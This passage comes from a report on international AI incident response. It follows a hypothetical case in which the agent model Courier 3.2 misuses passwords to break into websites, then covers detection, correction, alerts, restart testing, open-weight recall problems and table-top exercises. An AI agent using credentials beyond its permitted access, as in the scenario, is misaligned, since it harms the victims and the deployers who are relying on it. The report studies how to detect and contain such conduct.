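Larkfield was wrong about the browser tool. The agent in Palmera's port had used host B's tool, which has different code. Larkfield then tests versions 3.1 and 3.2 with several other tools. Only 3.2 shows the same behaviour, so the fault is in the new version's weights.

Mistakes like this are common early in an incident. According to Security Magazine, when the internet company Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025, its response team at first misidentified the cause, partly because the company's status page had also gone down.

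The alert's advice still worked for everyone who followed it, because cutting off outside websites stopped the agent whichever part was at fault. But host B read the last lines, decided that the problem was somebody else's and put off its log search until the next day. The correction is therefore addressed to those readers first:

> **CORRECTION to case 0309.** We were wrong about host B. The fault is in Courier 3.2 itself, so it affects every service that runs the model. If you took no action because you use host B, you need to act now.

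Larkfield sends the correction to everyone who received the first alert and phones host B. Correcting the web page alone would not have been enough, because people who thought they were safe had no reason to check it again.

Agents used by host B's customers could open outside websites for 31 hours after the other services had turned browsing off. If host B handles 30% of Courier's use, that is as much exposure as about nine hours across the whole service (0.30 × 31 ≈ 9). But version 3.2 had already been running everywhere for 192 hours before the first phone call, so detecting the fault a day sooner would have prevented more harm than getting the cause right the first time.

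### The two countries without an AI authority

Palmera's CERT received the alert at hour 9 but did not read it until hour 24, because nobody was on duty overnight. It then compared a list of addresses with the port's login records, which required little knowledge of AI, and by hour 28 it had found the evidence that disproved Larkfield's theory.

The government's block at hour 40 did less good. The agent in the port had been working for a freight company in Rotterdam, which the block did not affect. Within Palmera, the block cut off clinics that had already returned to the safe version. It also stopped the local logistics company from downloading its agents' logs until the CERT arranged an exception a day later. The government could instead have ordered companies to stop using version 3.2 and keep their records.

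Isola has no CERT to receive the alert. At hour 33 the logistics software's maker phones an IT manager at the health ministry, who reasonably suspects a scam because a stranger is asking for urgent password changes. The US government then uses the UN's contact directory to reach Isola's foreign ministry, which confirms the story at hour 47. Isola needs both contacts because only the software company knows which server is affected and only the diplomats can vouch for the warning.

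### Restarting the agent and closing the case

Before releasing version 3.3, Larkfield has to show that the fault is gone. In its tests, version 3.2 misused a password about once in every 2,000 times a website refused it access. If version 3.3 gets through 6,000 refusals without misusing a password, Larkfield can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000.

If Courier's agents meet 1,000 refusals a day, an intrusion rate just under one in 2,000 refusals is still too high, because it would allow an intrusion about every two days. Larkfield therefore adds a circuit breaker that blocks any password the user has not approved for that website. An executive reviews the remaining risk and approves the restart.

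Larkfield closes the case on day 30, after every host has confirmed that version 3.2 is gone, each victim has changed its passwords, and two weeks have passed with no new logins. Its closing message gives the cause, repeats the correction and lists the restrictions that recipients can lift. Some legal work continues. If the French company filed its second NIS2 report at hour 72, its final report is due on 12 April, four days after Larkfield closes the case.

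### A target for each delay

No standard sets targets for these stages, so the ones below are suggestions. For comparison, OpenAI took at least 29 days to review and send its Medicare warning. The warning then sat in an inbox for more than 35 hours.

| Delay | Target | In the Courier case | Sign that someone is missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 day after the first intrusion | about 5 days | victims report intrusions before the developer's monitors do |
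| Internal review | 4 hours | 3 hours | staff are still debating the cause and nobody has set a time to send |
| Sending | 2 hours | 2 hours to the first recipients, 29 to Isola | an email bounces, or an affected country has no named contact |
| Routing at the recipient | 2 hours | 15 hours in Palmera | no person has acknowledged the alert within an hour |
| Action | 1 day | 30 hours at host B | the faulty version is still logging in after the recipient has acknowledged the alert |

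A missed sign should prompt a specific response. For instance, if nobody acknowledges an alert within an hour, the sender phones, and an hour later it tries another office. Automatic replies don't count, because they show only that a mailbox works.

### The same fault in an open-weight model

Now suppose Larkfield had published Courier 3.2 for anyone to download. When the French company phones, Larkfield has no session to look up. The login came from a server that a cloud host rents to a small firm in Rotterdam. The host can identify the firm, but only the firm would have the agent's logs, if it kept any.

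Larkfield can't recall the model either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that anyone can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely. A licence can forbid dangerous uses but is hard to enforce. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

Larkfield's alert would now have to say "we cannot switch this model off", and it would have to go to three groups:

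- **Hosts.** Cloud companies can contact customers they know are running Courier. Platforms that offer the model for download can put a warning on its page and on the pages of models derived from it. If a platform simply deletes the page, people who already have a copy may never see the warning.
- **Deployers.** They can install a corrected version or cut off their agents' web access. Anyone with a fine-tuned copy has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which even well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, without standard tests always noticing.
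- **Defenders.** CERTs, security companies and possible victims can look for the agent's pattern of logins. They can also remove passwords from shared documents and require a second step at login, such as a code sent to a phone. These steps work no matter who is running the model.

Larkfield doesn't know who all these people are, so it has to make most of the alert public. Attackers will read it too, and some may download version 3.2 because it is good at finding passwords. In the hosted case, Larkfield could have fixed its own service before publishing anything.

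An open-weight model does have one advantage in an incident, which is that outside teams can test it without waiting for the developer. Palmera's CERT and a university in Japan could both download Courier without Larkfield's help, and several teams might have noticed the mistake about the browser tool within hours.

There would be no clear date for closing the case. Suppose 10,000 organisations run version 3.2, and each month half of those still using it replace it. About 5,000 would still be running it after one month, 1,250 after three months and 160 after six. Even this is probably optimistic, because the last organisations to respond are likely to be those that can't be reached or whose copies nobody maintains. Larkfield should keep its phone line open and send the alert again whenever a new victim appears.

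### What exercises have tested

Many organisations have not tested their response plans for AI incidents, according to The Future Society, whereas aviation and nuclear safety require regular exercises. The AI exercises held so far have covered parts of a case like Courier.

The most relevant table-top exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first part, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second part, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the government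 lost the leverage it had when dealing with a single company.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them about its model. They found that specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad warning or silence, which supports including a "do now" line in an alert. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

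Each of these sessions involved officials from only one country, so they couldn't show whether a warning from Berlin would reach the right officials in The Hague. The summary also includes no response times.

American exercises have involved companies more directly. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* looked at how companies and government could share information during AI security incidents. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook that CISA also intended to use with international partners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. An organisation in Isola's position would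 face similar doubt.

More exercises are planned, mostly about attacks that use AI. In October 2026 the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, approved table-top drills on frontier AI, with cyberattacks on banks among the scenarios (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). They had not announced a date by 17 October, according to *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026). In NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Estonia, participants used AI agents as tools in offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). The exercise is good practice for attacking a network, but it doesn't test whether anyone can warn six countries about a faulty agent.

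### Polaris II as a model

Public health has a better template. On 22 and 23 April 2026, the WHO ran Exercise Polaris II, in which more than 600 health emergency experts from 26 countries and areas worked with 25 partner agencies to respond to a fictional outbreak. The WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) describes the scenario, in which the outbreak had reached 27 countries and the WHO had declared it an international emergency.

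On the first day, each country reviewed reports of the outbreak, judged how far it might spread, activated its emergency team and looked for staff shortages. On the second day, countries asked one another for help and joined a conference of global leaders, according to PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026). Some teams used their real facilities. Malaysia's team worked from the health ministry's crisis centre. Brunei's team tested disease surveillance linked to its airport, then compared its traveller checks with those of neighbouring countries.

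Participants found weaknesses that would also matter for AI. An official from Paraguay said the region needed stronger early warning to reach the public before an emergency escalates. One from Colombia wanted information systems that could exchange data in time to support decisions. These accounts come from the organisers and participating governments, who have reasons to be positive, and include no measured response times. The WHO planned a fuller after-action report.

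WHO's annual Exercise Crystal is smaller but comes closer to testing notification. In December 2025, 31 countries and areas in the Western Pacific took part in the exercise, which tests how well they communicate under the International Health Regulations (WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025)).

An AI version of the Polaris exercise would need developers, cloud hosts and deployers as players, because a health ministry can test its own patients but cannot search a company's logs. The Courier case could serve as the script, with each player receiving only the information it would have in a real incident. The organisers would include the wrong first finding without warning anyone. They would start the exercise at night, measure all five delays, and include at least one country with no AI office and one with no CERT.

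The United States and China could rehearse a simpler version on their planned incident channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. An easy way to start would be a monthly test message that a named person must answer.
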